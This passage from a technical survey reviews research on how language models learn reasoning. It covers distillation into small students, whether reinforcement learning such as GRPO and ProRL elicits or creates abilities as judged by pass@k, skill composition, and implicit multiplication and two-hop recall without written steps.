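A student model that has learned real structure may be able to use it only on problems like those in its training. Magister and colleagues trained T5 to join the last letters of two words, then tested it on three and four words, where it scored 0% on both. PaLM, prompted with two-word examples, scored 94.8% and 63.0%. On coin flips, the student trained on two flips scored 86.7% on three, compared with 13.1% for a student trained on answers alone, but on four flips it did slightly worse than the answer-only student.

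Fu and colleagues tested their students on three other sets of school arithmetic problems. The three smaller students improved on all of them. The 11-billion-parameter student gained 11 points on one set and 1 on another, but lost 4 on the third. Many of Ho and colleagues' test questions shared a template with training questions, so they repeated some experiments with whole templates held out of training. The students kept a meaningful part of their ability.

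The best recent student models do well on new problems of the kinds they trained on. According to ProPakistani's *Tiny AI Model Humiliates Major Rivals From Google, OpenAI, Claude*, VibeThinker-3B solved 123 of 128 problems from April and May 2026 programming contests on its first attempt. Because the problems were new, it probably hadn't memorised the answers. But contest programming is one of the subjects it trained for, and its developers do not present it as a replacement for large general models.

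### When a stronger teacher is worse

Li, Yue and colleagues found that very small students may learn more from simpler solutions. They took 7,500 competition problems and had one teacher write short solutions and another write long ones with reflection and checking. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 students of six sizes on each set and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests:

| Student's parameters | Trained on short solutions | Trained on long solutions |
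|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5% | 14.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| 3 billion | 43.4% | 40.3% |
| 7 billion | 47.2% | 48.9% |
| 14 billion | 54.3% | 59.2% |
| 32 billion | 59.3% | 73.0% |

A 72-billion-parameter teacher was clearly better than a 3-billion one only for students with 7 billion parameters or more. The 0.5-billion student did better with the smaller teacher (20.4% against 16.9%), and for the 1.5- and 3-billion students the difference was under one point.

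Later results suggest that this apparent new size threshold for long reasoning, somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, isn't fixed. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from long solutions, and VibeThinker-3B did much better. DeepSeek used about a hundred times as many examples as Li, Yue and colleagues, and started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues had found that such a model had less trouble with long solutions than a general one of the same size, and suspected that small students lack the background knowledge to follow them. Mixing long and short solutions also helped their 3-billion-parameter student, which scored 45.9% with one long solution for every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone.

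### Induced or transferred

Distillation induces step-by-step reasoning, but it is less clear whether the student already had the ability in some form. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter student's single-attempt accuracy after distillation with the share of problems it could solve in several attempts before distillation. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the single-attempt accuracy was still 10 to 19 points lower. Most of the improvement could therefore have been elicitation, with the student solving more reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally.

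The R1 students seem to have acquired new abilities from their teacher's solutions. When DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of on R1's solutions, it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled version scored 72.6%. Reinforcement learning relies on the model's own successful attempts, so R1's solutions probably supplied something that the student rarely or never produced on its own. More reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap, but Wang and Heckel found that the R1 students kept their lead after extra training, which also suggests that they had learned something new.

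For short solutions, the method doesn't need a teacher in which the ability has already emerged. When Magister and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, it scored 19.9%, compared with 18.4% when trained on solutions from GPT-3 and 22.0% on solutions from PaLM. The large model mainly saved people the work of writing solutions, so the training induced the ability directly. Training on long reasoning is closer to transferring the ability from one model to another. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a student model needs to see, and its student models learned these from a model that had already learned to do them.

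## Long reasoning with self-checking: what reinforcement learning adds to a base model

DeepSeek's small student models learned to check their work by imitating R1, which had learned the habit through reinforcement learning. The company also tested whether reinforcement learning could produce self-checking without examples to imitate, by applying it directly to a base model. Researchers call this approach zero RL, and DeepSeek named the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Researchers have since disagreed about whether such training creates new reasoning abilities or only makes a model use those it gained in pretraining.

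### Comparing each attempt with its group

For each training problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and each earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

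Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are correct, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, its $A_i$ is about 2.6, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

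This dependence on occasional success is one reason to suspect that the method only elicits abilities the base model already has. The gains can still be very large. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions also grew longer during training, and it began to recheck and correct earlier steps. DeepSeek said the model had developed this self-checking without being taught.

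### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

Base models already check their work before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, credit this finding to Gandhi and colleagues (2025) and Liu and colleagues (2025). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that many of the correct solutions they picked out from a base model's 2,048 attempts at the hardest AIME 2024 problems were long and included reflection. This isn't surprising, since people check their work in the text that models are pretrained on.

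Reinforcement learning makes self-checking far more common. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the word "Wait" appeared about 0.3 times per solution before training and 5.7 times after it, and the average solution doubled in length.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show how training can make a behavior common without creating it. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model an unfamiliar arithmetic in which the numbers from 0 to 10 had new names. Each problem listed operations and gave either the starting number or the result, and the model had to find the other. It could work through the operations forward or backward, and each strategy suited one kind of problem. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of the model on only forward solutions, another on only backward ones, and a third on a random mixture.

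All three copies solved about 80% of problems with two to five operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to problems with six to nine. The copy that had seen both strategies learned which one suited which problem and rose to at least 95%. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, because neither discovered the strategy it was missing. When most of the training problems suited forward reasoning, forward reasoning became correspondingly more common. Self-checking may have spread through R1-Zero's solutions in the same way, because it suited hard mathematics problems. The runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps, so longer training might have uncovered a new strategy.

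### Success in many attempts

Single-attempt accuracy rises whether training creates an ability or makes an occasional success routine. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Suppose a test has ten problems and a base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After training, the model solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5% and the trained model 54%. With 16 attempts the scores are 56% and 60%, and with 64 attempts they are 96% and 60%. The trained model is much more reliable, but it can solve fewer problems.

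Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion to versions that others had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when allowed more attempts, typically tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. The pattern was the same for programming and mathematics problems with images.

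A base model could reach a right answer by luck if it makes enough attempts. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain right answers in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

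During training, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what these trained models can do. For the models and tests they used, the pass@k results are good evidence that most of the improvement came from elicitation. They also claim that the trained models' reasoning was already among the solutions the base model tends to produce. The evidence for this is weaker because the direct test, which measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, covered only two problems.

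### Training for longer

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training was too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning at first concentrates on solutions that already work, which can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and that with prolonged training the model explores less likely solutions and the range widens.

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the best-known attempt at this. It trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student for much longer than usual. To keep the student exploring, ProRL penalised it for straying from a reference model and periodically reset that reference. ProRL reports that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model could not, even with extensive sampling.

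Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's developers, tested this claim in *The Invisible Leash?* They gave the starting model and the ProRL model thousands of attempts per question, up to 16,384 on some puzzles, and recorded which questions each solved at least once. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

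The results varied between kinds of puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30% and the starting model 40%.

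Some of the gains and losses are due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may not solve it in a given test. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, and losses were more than three times as common. ProRL's 48 gains show that prolonged training can help a model solve some new problems, but not that it increases the total number the model can solve.

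Wu and colleagues also followed a 300-step run that used the same starting model. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of newly solved problems on an Olympiad set fell from 13 to 5, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. The two-stage theory predicts the opposite for long training, although all 300 steps may belong to the first stage. In another comparison, supervised fine-tuning widened the range of problems a Qwen model could solve, while reinforcement learning on the same data narrowed it. On Minerva, the base model solved 63% of problems within 256 attempts, the supervised version 67% and the reinforcement learning version 55%.

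### Composing known skills

Another reply is that Yue and colleagues tested the wrong problems. If a base model can already solve nearly everything on a test within a few hundred attempts, training on similar problems is unlikely to produce anything new. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a task that the model could not have seen in pretraining. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes the vowels and another reverses the string, so applying both in that order turns "banana" into "bnn" and then "nnb".

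In the first stage, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned what each function does through supervised fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. The model saw the functions' definitions while writing those solutions, but the researchers removed the definitions from the training examples so that it had to memorise them. In the second stage, it practised by reinforcement learning with only the functions' names visible. The researchers tested it on functions they had left out of the second stage.

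Practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but left accuracy on combinations of three or more near zero. Practice on pairs raised accuracy on combinations of three from 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised combinations that long. The lead of the model that had practised single functions and pairs over the first-stage model also grew with more attempts, the reverse of Yue's pattern. On combinations of five functions, it was 4 points with one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024.

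Practice in combining string functions improved results on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills scored about 17% on three-number problems, and one that had also done the string practice scored 35%. The string practice did not help a model that lacked the basic skills.

Some of the improvement may have come from undoing a habit that the first stage of training had created. That stage trained the model on about 116,000 solutions that each used a single function. Afterwards, more than half of the model's answers to problems combining three functions ignored the combination, and reinforcement learning eliminated these errors. But undoing a habit wouldn't easily explain why the gap kept growing across a thousand attempts.

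In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model from scratch on an artificial grammar, which gave them more control over what it had already learned. The model shortens a string of letters by applying rules. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only steps that apply a single rule. The test limited solutions to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

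Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterward, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to combine rules into single steps, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. Because the researchers knew the whole grammar, they could confirm that the shortcuts were valid. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single-rule steps after about 12,500. In this task, a short training run would have ended before the shortcuts spread, as supporters of prolonged training would expect.

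In both studies, fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions worked much worse than reinforcement learning. In Yuan's experiment it reached 15% on pairs of functions, compared with 64%. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to the failed attempts, which this kind of fine-tuning throws away. Under GRPO, the push on any feature of a solution, such as a particular shortcut, is proportional to

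$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

where $n$ of the $G$ attempts succeed, and the feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of those successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The difference is 0.50 − 0.75, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Fine-tuning on the successes would copy it, because it appears in half of them.

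Other results on composition are mixed:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they rarely learned to combine them. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training gave no reward for combining skills.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems to 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.
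- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and unfamiliar forms of solution, but remained weak on some of the forms.
- Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that the ability to combine operations on grids came from a few well-chosen supervised examples, and that reinforcement learning added no further depth.

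Ma and Anand's result is the hardest to reconcile with Yuan's. In Yuan's study, supervised training covered only single functions, but reinforcement learning still extended the model to longer combinations. The two studies used different tasks and different supervised data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Learning when to use a step

In 2025, Venhoff and colleagues took a position between the two sides. They argued, according to Zhang and colleagues, that base models already have reasoning behaviours such as checking and backtracking, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to use them.

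Zhang and colleagues tested several related explanations by changing how a base model writes its solutions. They used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a version they trained with GRPO, and gave each model 16 attempts at 120 AIME problems. In the most revealing test, both models predicted the next token at every step. The researchers used the base model's token unless the two models' first choices differed, which happened about 4% of the time. In those cases they used the trained model's token.

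| How the solution was written | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token where they differed | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |

When the base model's output included 4% of tokens from the trained model, it recovered about 90% of the single-attempt gain. Starting with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered about a third. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the base model much worse, so the trained model's advantage doesn't come from using "Wait" more often. Sampling that favours solutions already probable under the base model gave no consistent improvement on AIME, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes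 those solutions more probable.

These results partly fit Venhoff's account, because the timing of a check seems to matter. But most of the tokens taken from the trained model had nothing to do with checking. In a sample of successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary wording changes, and fewer than 3% were opening words or signs of reflection. Although the trained model chose only 4% of the tokens, its contribution was not necessarily small. A typical solution had about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 of them, and each choice affected everything the base model wrote afterwards.

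The experiment is also relevant to the loss of range that Yue and colleagues found. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore still useful to a model that had kept more of its variety. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

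A trained model can also give better answers without relying on the reasoning it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and asked for the answer immediately. If the answer hardly changes, the model did not need the rest of the reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, and on 19 of them its answers came to depend less on the written reasoning. On puzzles where the reasoning mattered little after training, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The reasoning reliably became more important only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. Better scores and longer solutions are therefore not enough to show that training induced step-by-step reasoning.

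### How few trained weights are enough

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how small a change to a model's weights can be and still improve its reasoning. An ordinary LoRA adapter for a large model has millions of trained numbers, so they designed a smaller one. It changes each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W + U\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^{\top}$$

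The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions in $W$, and each $P_i$ is a small random matrix. These all stay fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Different layers can share the same $v_i$, so the whole model may have only a handful of trained numbers.

Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91% when it trained only 13 parameters, and to 95% when it trained 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. On six mathematics tests, including some harder than GSM8K, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

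Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, enough for 26 characters of plain text. They can't contain the facts and procedures of school mathematics, so the model must already have known those. Morris and colleagues suggest that the training may have changed only the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. Results with very little training data also suggest that the model already had the knowledge. Morris and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning succeeded with a single example, and Wang and Heckel's models also needed only one problem with a known answer. Wu and colleagues cite a result in which models improved even when the rewards were unrelated to whether the answers were right. Such rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so they must have brought out something it already had.

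However, a behaviour can be new even if a small update, which adds little information, is enough to produce it. A model that can already apply two functions may need very little information to learn to apply one after the other, yet this could let it solve problems it had never solved before. Yuan's model may be an example, although nobody has measured how small an update it needs.

The number of parameters that need to be trained also depends on the training method and the model. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning on the same task, perhaps because the update also has to store the wording of the example solutions. A large update is therefore not good evidence that a model has acquired a new ability. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar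 problems.

The starting score is also uncertain. In their comparison on harder tests, Morris and colleagues used published results in which the same untrained Qwen model scored 88% on GSM8K, not 76%. Much of the 15-point gain on GSM8K may therefore come from prompting or answer format. The gains on harder tests are more informative, but all the evidence comes from mathematics.

### What would count as acquisition

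Reinforcement learning has given a model a new ability, in the practical sense used here, if three conditions hold. First, the base model fails even with good prompting and a large but feasible number of attempts. Second, after reinforcement learning, the model succeeds within a few attempts on problems kept out of training. Third, it succeeds by valid steps rather than by a shortcut that happens to earn the reward. If the base model fails in all of 1,024 attempts, success may still have been possible, but we can be 95% confident that its chance was below about 0.3% per attempt.

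The equation for the ideal result of reinforcement learning, in which the reward multiplies the probability each answer already had, doesn't rule this out. With a weak enough penalty for straying from the original model ($\beta = 0.05$), an answer with a one-in-a-million chance can become almost certain. In practice, the model would almost never produce such an answer during training, so there would be nothing to reinforce. Abdulsalam's and Yuan's models got round this by learning on easier problems and applying what they had learned to harder ones.

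Abdulsalam's grammar experiment comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Yuan's string experiment is also strong evidence, although the first stage of training may have hidden some of the model's ability to combine functions. ProRL's 48 newly solved questions are possible cases, but Wu and colleagues warn that with thousands of attempts, even a rare checking error can affect the count.

Reinforcement learning is better described as eliciting the self-checking in R1-Zero than as inducing it, because base models already check themselves. The same is true of most of the gains that Yue and colleagues studied, since the base models could solve the same problems given more attempts. In both cases, though, training turned occasional successes into reliable ones.

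Acquisition is harder to show in an ordinary language model, because outsiders rarely know what was in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues tried this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to simplify logical circuits. After training, the model found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. It also applied its new shortcuts to different variables, and to one type of problem that had never required them during training. Since the model occasionally produced these solutions before training, it probably started with some trace of the ability, and training built on it.

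## Multiplication and two-step recall without written steps: where ordinary fine-tuning fails

The reasoning models in the last two sections write out their steps. A model that has to answer immediately must do all the intermediate work in its activations. Researchers mostly study this by having models multiply long numbers or answer questions that combine two facts. Fine-tuning on questions and answers often fails on both tasks, although a different training signal can succeed with the same model.

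### What each digit of a product depends on

Take 47 × 86. Counting digits from the right and starting at zero, the first number has $a_0 = 7$ and $a_1 = 4$, and the second has $b_0 = 6$ and $b_1 = 8$. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, describe the calculation with a running total $t_k$ for each position $k$:

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor t_k/10 \rfloor$$

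Here $c_k$ is a digit of the answer and $r_k$ is the carry to the next position.

| Position | Products | Carry in | Running total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4×6 + 7×8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4×8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When two two-digit numbers multiply to give 4,042, only one of the four digit-by-digit products contributes directly to the hundreds digit, but the other three can affect it through carrying. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products, four directly and six through carrying.

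Models trained only on questions and answers do poorly at multiplication without written steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, on 808,000 multiplication problems. It got 29% right with four-digit numbers and 1% with five-digit numbers. Bai and colleagues trained a much smaller two-layer model from scratch on about 81,000 four-digit problems, and it got about 1% right. A 12-layer version did no better.

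The two-layer model got about 81% of individual digits right after 13 passes through the data, and continuing to 60 passes did not improve its score. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between.

Larger models can do better. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, a model trained for arithmetic. Its 2-billion-parameter version reached 95% on four-digit numbers and 90% on five-digit numbers without written steps. Scale can therefore make up for some of what the training signal lacks, but that model is about 17 times the size of GPT-2 Small.

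### Removing the written steps gradually

Deng and colleagues got GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers by changing the training data over time. The model first learns to write its working. For 12 × 34, it writes 48 + 360 and then the answer, 408. All numbers appear with their digits reversed, so the working is the six tokens "8 4 + 0 6 3". The researchers then delete the first token of the working from the training examples and continue training, then delete the next, until only the question and answer remain. If the question is $x$, the working is $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and the answer is $y$, the loss after $s$ deletions is

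$$-\log P(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x)$$

At each stage the model has to do only slightly more of the calculation internally. For seven-digit numbers, the researchers deleted eight tokens per pass through the data, so all 148 tokens of working were gone after about 19 passes.

Each deletion changed the loss abruptly, which made training unstable, so the researchers reset the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) after each one. They also deleted a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases, to give the model some practice at the next stage before it got there. Training went worse when they left out either measure, deleted tokens twice as fast, or started deleting from the end of the working.

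| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The models in the two middle columns have the same architecture and do the same task at the same speed. GPT-2 Small was therefore big enough to multiply nine-digit numbers, but training on answers alone had failed to find the right weights. With 11-digit numbers, the model could not learn to work without writing any steps, although it scored over 70% when it still wrote some. Deng and colleagues tested each model on numbers of the length it had trained on, so the results don't show whether it could multiply numbers of other lengths.

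The method helped less with school mathematics. On GSM8K, it raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy from 38% to 51%, compared with 68% when the model wrote out its steps. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, rose only from 28% to 31%, compared with 74% with written steps. This may be because each word problem needs its own plan, unlike multiplication, which follows the same procedure every time.

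### Inside the models that succeed and fail

Bai and colleagues trained another copy of their two-layer model by gradually removing the written steps, and it got every four-digit test problem right. This copy started from random weights, so training taught it a new ability rather than eliciting one it already had. They then compared it with the copy that had failed.

When the researchers changed one digit of a question, the successful model's predictions shifted for all the answer digits that should depend on it. The failed model missed many of these links, mainly those from the early digits to the middle of the answer. The researchers also tried to read the running total $t_k$ from each model's activations with a simple linear formula, which worked much better on the successful model.

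In the first of the successful model's two layers, each attention head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about their product at the current position. In the second layer, heads collect the stored products needed for the next answer digit. The failed model lacks this pattern, so attention was a bottleneck here, as it was for copying.

To test this diagnosis, Bai and colleagues trained the model on answers alone but added a second loss. Two heads in the second layer each had to predict the running total at every position, through a linear formula trained with the model:

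$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}\,(\hat{t}_k - t_k)^2$$

For 47 × 86, the targets would be 42, 84, 40 and 4. With these targets added, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps, which is strong evidence that the missing running total was the obstacle. The fix is less useful as a general method, because the last digit of each target is a digit of the answer, and someone has to know the algorithm to write the targets. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it is specific to multiplication.

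*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) traces the difficulty to writing numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough to multiply. This supports the view that multiplication itself doesn't require much model capacity. The grid doesn't directly help a language model, because text arrives as a line of tokens.

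### Two facts that do not combine

To name the wife of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed it and that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Lennon is the bridge between the two facts. Questions about famous people are a poor test of two-step recall, because the model may have seen the two facts already combined in its training text.

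In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts. They made 693 sets of three names, each linked by two facts: for example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the sets, the training data contained both facts and the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts. Every question appeared in 30 different wordings.

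Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were fine-tuned on this data and tested on the combined questions for the 243 sets. The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance. In the two open models, the loss on the right answer was also about the same as on a randomly chosen one, so a metric that gives partial credit would not have shown progress either.

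Balesni and colleagues then tried two fixes. A model processes text one layer after another, so it can't use the first fact to find the second if the first is stored in a later layer. They trained the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, but the models still failed. This was not very surprising, since facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, and the models had scored far below half. They also tried adding a loss that pushed the activations at the end of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse" towards "Hay". The models learned this for the training questions but not for new ones.

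The models did better than chance under three other conditions:

- **Both facts in the same training document.** This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model may simply learn to associate Russ with Showing.
- **Both facts in the prompt.** The model had not been fine-tuned on them, and the prompt also contained facts about ten other sets of names.
- **One invented fact and one real one.** Llama 3 learned, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator.

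The last condition is the most informative, because no training text could have linked the fictional person to the answer. Across 17 collections of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the combined questions. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it answered roughly a third of the questions it had the knowledge to answer.

### Why a learned fact is hard to use

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the bridge has to serve as both an output and an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay". To answer the combined question, it has to use Hay to look up another fact, and the same activations may not work for both.

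Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a mismatch of this kind in eight-layer models trained from scratch on invented symbols. The models saw every fact individually but only some of the combined questions. They could answer new combined questions only if the second fact had already served as a second step in training. The failures arose in the upper layers. When a fact is trained on its own, the lower layers find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into a word and never learn to look up the fact themselves.

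This may also explain Balesni's results. The model had never used the invented facts in the 243 test sets as a second step, but pretraining could have given it practice doing so with facts about Scala. Zhang and colleagues largely solved the problem in their own models by running the text through the same layers twice, which makes every fact available for the second step.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, improved two-step recall after fine-tuning without changing the architecture. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. Asked for the head of state of her country, the model often names the leader of her old country, or just says "Japan". Shi recorded the original model's activations as it read the new country's name in a neutral sentence, and inserted them at the end of the phrase describing her country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised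 accuracy on such questions from 21–28%, depending on how the fact had been taught, to about 55%, which shows that the model could do the second step once the country was represented in a form it could use.

Shi then trained models to produce that form themselves, by adding this term to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the trained model's activation vector at the end of "the country of citizenship of" the woman, and $e$ is the original model's vector at "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Another term keeps the activations for other people unchanged. The training includes no two-step questions.

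On Balesni's test with one invented and one real fact, Llama 3 8B scored 17% after ordinary fine-tuning, at most 22% with Balesni's extra losses, and 49% with Shi's. The ceiling was 67%, the score when the question named the real entity directly. In a separate test on altered real-world facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% of two-step questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with the new term. Adding practice questions written by another language model gave 27%, so a lack of reasoning examples was not the problem.

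Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of target. When Shi kept everything else fixed but pulled the activations towards the vector that makes the model say "Japan", accuracy was only 22–23% across three models. These experiments all use a bridge that the model already knows from pretraining, so they do not show that the method would work for Russ and Hay, where both facts and the bridge are new.

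The choice of which tokens to train on can also matter. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built models that pass the bridge from one round of processing to the next as if it were an input word. Two of the three versions answered new two-step questions almost perfectly when training covered only the answers. When training covered every token, as in ordinary pretraining, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model still recalled both facts.

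### Training small models to use filler tokens

A chain of thought gives a model intermediate results to read back and more tokens over which to compute. Filler tokens, which are meaningless text such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, provide only the second benefit. The model can use the activations at those positions to run calculations in parallel. Filler doesn't let it run a longer sequence of steps, because each dot passes through the same fixed number of layers and contains no intermediate result to read back.

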